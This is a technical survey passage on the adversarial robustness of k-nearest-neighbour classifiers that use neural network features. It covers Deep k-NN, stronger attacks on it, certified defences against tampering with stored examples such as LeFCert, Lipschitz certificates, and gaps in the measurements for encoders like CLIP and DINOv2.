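*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) is the best-known attempt to use feature-space neighbours against attacks. At every layer of a network, the classifier finds the 75 training examples whose representations are most similar to the input's. It then picks the label with the fewest disagreeing neighbours over all layers. It also computes a credibility score by comparing the amount of disagreement with what is normal for a set of held-out examples. The score is low when the training data don't support the chosen label.

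The idea was that a small change to an image grows as it passes through the network, so the neighbours in the early layers should still have the right label. In the first results, deep k-NN kept 94.4% accuracy on MNIST, 80.5% on photographs of house numbers and 74.5% on German traffic signs against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a short ℓ2 change, while the undefended networks kept less than 5%. Another attack, which changed each pixel by up to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.1 on the three data sets, reduced deep k-NN's accuracy to between 13% and 18%.

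But these attacks targeted the network, so they tested only whether its adversarial examples transfer to deep k-NN. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the neighbour search itself, by making the image's first-layer representation resemble that of an image from another class. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and on 70.0% of house numbers with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that the successful changes made the images ambiguous to people too.

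In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner found much smaller adversarial changes with a better attack. They replaced the neighbour count with a smooth function of the distances in all layers, then followed its gradient through the network. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, their attack reduced deep k-NN's accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%, compared with 88.91% under Papernot and McDaniel's attack. With changes of up to 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. A version without a fixed limit did the same with a mean ℓ2 change of 2.16.

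Most of the adversarial examples had low credibility, so a filter could catch many of them. Rejecting everything with a credibility below 0.1 still let through 28% of those made at 0.2 and 43% of those made at 0.3. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST.

The improved attack from 2020 lowered the estimates again. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* compares three defences on MNIST. The third defence, by Dubey and colleagues, finds neighbours using a single compressed vector built from several layers. Each figure is the mean ℓ2 change over 100 correctly classified digits, and the top row comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

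| Classifier | Ordinary network, 2019 attack | Ordinary network, 2020 attack | Adversarially trained network, 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | – | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep k-NN, all layers | 1.99 | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| k-NN on one late layer | 2.10 | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 2.01 | 1.26 | 2.40 |

All three defences looked much more robust than the ordinary network under the 2019 attack. Most of that advantage disappeared under the 2020 attack, and the third defence did worse than no defence. None of the three matched adversarial training alone. All of these figures are upper bounds.

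Credibility was more robust to attack. When the attack had to produce examples with the highest possible credibility, the mean change rose to 4.03, which is large enough for people to see easily. The paper warns that a better attack might overturn this result.

Most of the robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers on neural network features seems to come from the encoder. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the final layer of robust networks with k-NN and got similar accuracy under attack. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) found that deep k-NN's accuracy under attack dropped sharply in deeper layers, while its ordinary accuracy rose. On ImageNet, *THAT* (2021) reports 15% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack for nearest neighbours on an ordinary encoder, compared with 0.66% for a normal classifier. Adversarial training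 raised the nearest-neighbour accuracy to 35.4%.

In Sitawarin and Wagner's CIFAR-10 tests, k-NN lowered the mean change needed to fool an ordinary network from 0.21 to 0.14, but raised it from 1.24 to 2.30 for an adversarially trained one. The second result needs a retest because it comes from using the older attack on k-NN and a different attack on the network.

### Changing the stored examples instead of the query

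An attacker may be able to change the classifier's stored examples, for instance by contributing images to a public collection. The robustness radius does not measure vulnerability to this attack, because it is defined for changes to the query while the classifier stays fixed.

In the three-point example, an attacker has to move z by 1.414 to change its label. If the attacker can move b instead, slightly more than 0.472 is enough to bring it closer to z than a₁ and a₂ are. If all three stored points can move, slightly more than 0.236 each is enough, with b moving towards z and the other two moving away. This is the triangle bound at z, so the bound is exact for changes to the stored points but loose for changes to the query. If the attacker can replace one stored example with anything, 1-NN has no protection, because a copy of the query with the wrong label will be its nearest neighbour.

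Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, certify a classifier against such replacements. Their method, LeFCert, uses encoders such as CLIP, which maps images and captions to vectors in the same space. The classifier stores K labelled images per class. To score a class, it sorts the query's distances to that class's images, drops the M smallest and M largest, and adds up the rest. It then adds a term based on the query's distance to a caption naming the class, and predicts the class with the lowest score.

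Dropping the extremes limits what a few bad examples can do. Ignore the captions and let M be 1, with these distances:

| Class | Distances to stored images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 2.8 |

An attacker who replaces one image can raise A's score to 1.2 at most, by making the 0.2 very large, or lower B's score to 2.6, by turning the 1.1 into 0. A wins either way, so the label is certified against one replacement. If the attacker replaces two images in class A, trimming leaves one extreme distance in the score. LeFCert uses cosine distance, which can be as large as 2, so A's score could reach 2.9 and the guarantee fails.

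On a subset of ImageNet, LeFCert certified 92% of queries as correct under any three replacements, compared with 70% for an earlier method that ignored captions. The test had only about 50 queries, so these percentages are rough.

A second version, LeFCert-L, assumes that the attacker can change each of T stored images by at most r in ℓ2. To get a value for L, it averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of an image. If the feature vectors have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged encoder has L = √(2/π)/σ for any network. With σ = 0.5, L is about 1.6, so changing a stored image by r moves its feature vector by at most 1.6r. A variant that also removes noise from the images certified 48% of queries against seven altered images, while the older methods certified none. But the older methods allow the attacker to replace the seven images entirely, a much harder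 test.

Lai and colleagues use L only for stored images, but the same inequality would also cover changes to the query. The guarantee would be small because averaged feature vectors have length at most 1. Half the gap between two distances is therefore at most 1, and with σ = 0.5 the triangle bound can certify at most 0.63.

### Recent guarantees for changes to the query

Touza proves a triangle bound for learned distances, which divides a gap between distances by 2κ. The bound also covers k-NN, but κ can be huge. The learned distance weights the input coordinates differently in different regions. Under the weight limits used in the experiments, κ is at least 4,820ϱ²/τ, where ϱ is the radius of a ball containing all the data and τ is the median squared distance from a training point to the nearest of four reference points. ϱ² is normally larger than τ, but even if they were equal, a gap of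 1 would certify robustness only to changes of up to about 0.0001. The formula uses the most extreme weights allowed instead of the learned ones, so the classifier may be far more stable than the bound implies. The experiments used tables of measurements and compressed images, without a deep encoder, and tested random noise instead of attacks.

Ghosh and colleagues study retrieval, where the output is the set of the k most similar images. They define the radius as the largest change to the query that leaves this set the same. This radius can be much smaller than the robustness radius. At z in the three-point example, a₁ and a₂ are tied for nearest, so an arbitrarily small step can change which one 1-NN retrieves, although the label stays the same for steps up to 1.414.

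Their method adds a small patch to the query and fine-tunes the network to put the patched query in a new dummy class. It then adds the patch to the stored images and retrieves those that the network most confidently puts in the dummy class. They derive a radius of γ/(2L), where γ is the margin by which the dummy class outscores the other classes on the patched query. The proof assumes that the patch hardly affects other images and that the fine-tuned network stays fixed while the query changes. In practice, the method fine-tunes the network again for every query, so the proof doesn't cover an image that an attacker altered before fine-tuning. The experiments test robustness to noise, so they don't show whether the method withstands such an attack.

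Lipschitz networks limit L by design. Brau and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which every layer has L ≤ 1, for instance because its weight matrix is kept orthogonal and so preserves lengths. Computing the certificate from the gap between the top two scores then takes only one run of the network. In their comparison on a CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a large gap of 10.2, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24. If such a network were the encoder for 1-NN, the feature radius itself would be a valid certificate.

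Two problems remain. The first is that software can miscalculate L. One common method approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certificate too large. Other researchers exploited flaws in one published certifier to make it report 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at radius 1.58, although attacks could still succeed within that distance. The second problem is that attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite L over all possible inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

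The guarantees differ in what stays the same and what the attacker may change:

| Work | What stays the same | Allowed change to the query | Allowed change to stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and Wagner, 1-NN with L = 1 | Label | ℓ2, up to half the feature gap | None |
| LeFCert | Label | None | Any change to T examples |
| LeFCert-L | Label | None | ℓ2 change of up to r to each of T examples |
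| Touza | Label | ℓ2, up to the gap divided by 2κ | None |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Retrieved set, under the assumptions above | Up to γ/(2L) | None |
| Lipschitz networks | Label | Up to the certificate | Not applicable |

### Missing measurements for modern encoders

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published robustness radii for k-NN on modern encoders such as CLIP or DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. The closest results are for attacks of a fixed size or for ordinary disturbances.

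*Beyond Classification* (2025) found that a small DINOv2 model performed well under blur, compression and loss of colour, but a standard gradient attack ruined its performance. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence for a detector of faulty products that uses DINOv2 features, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The smallest of three encoders did best, and the paper suggests that larger ones amplify small changes more. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) defines a radius for encoders, but only for common disturbances, and leaves attacks to future work.

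*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO encoders against changes of up to 4/255. The resulting similarity measures were more robust and agreed better with human judgements of which images look alike. The paper tested robustness against particular attacks and did not certify it.

Upper bounds on the missing radii should be fairly easy to get, since the 2020 attack needs only an encoder with a gradient and a set of stored examples. Useful lower bounds will be harder to get, because most of CLIP's and DINOv2's image encoders are transformers, and averaging over noise makes these encoders less accurate.
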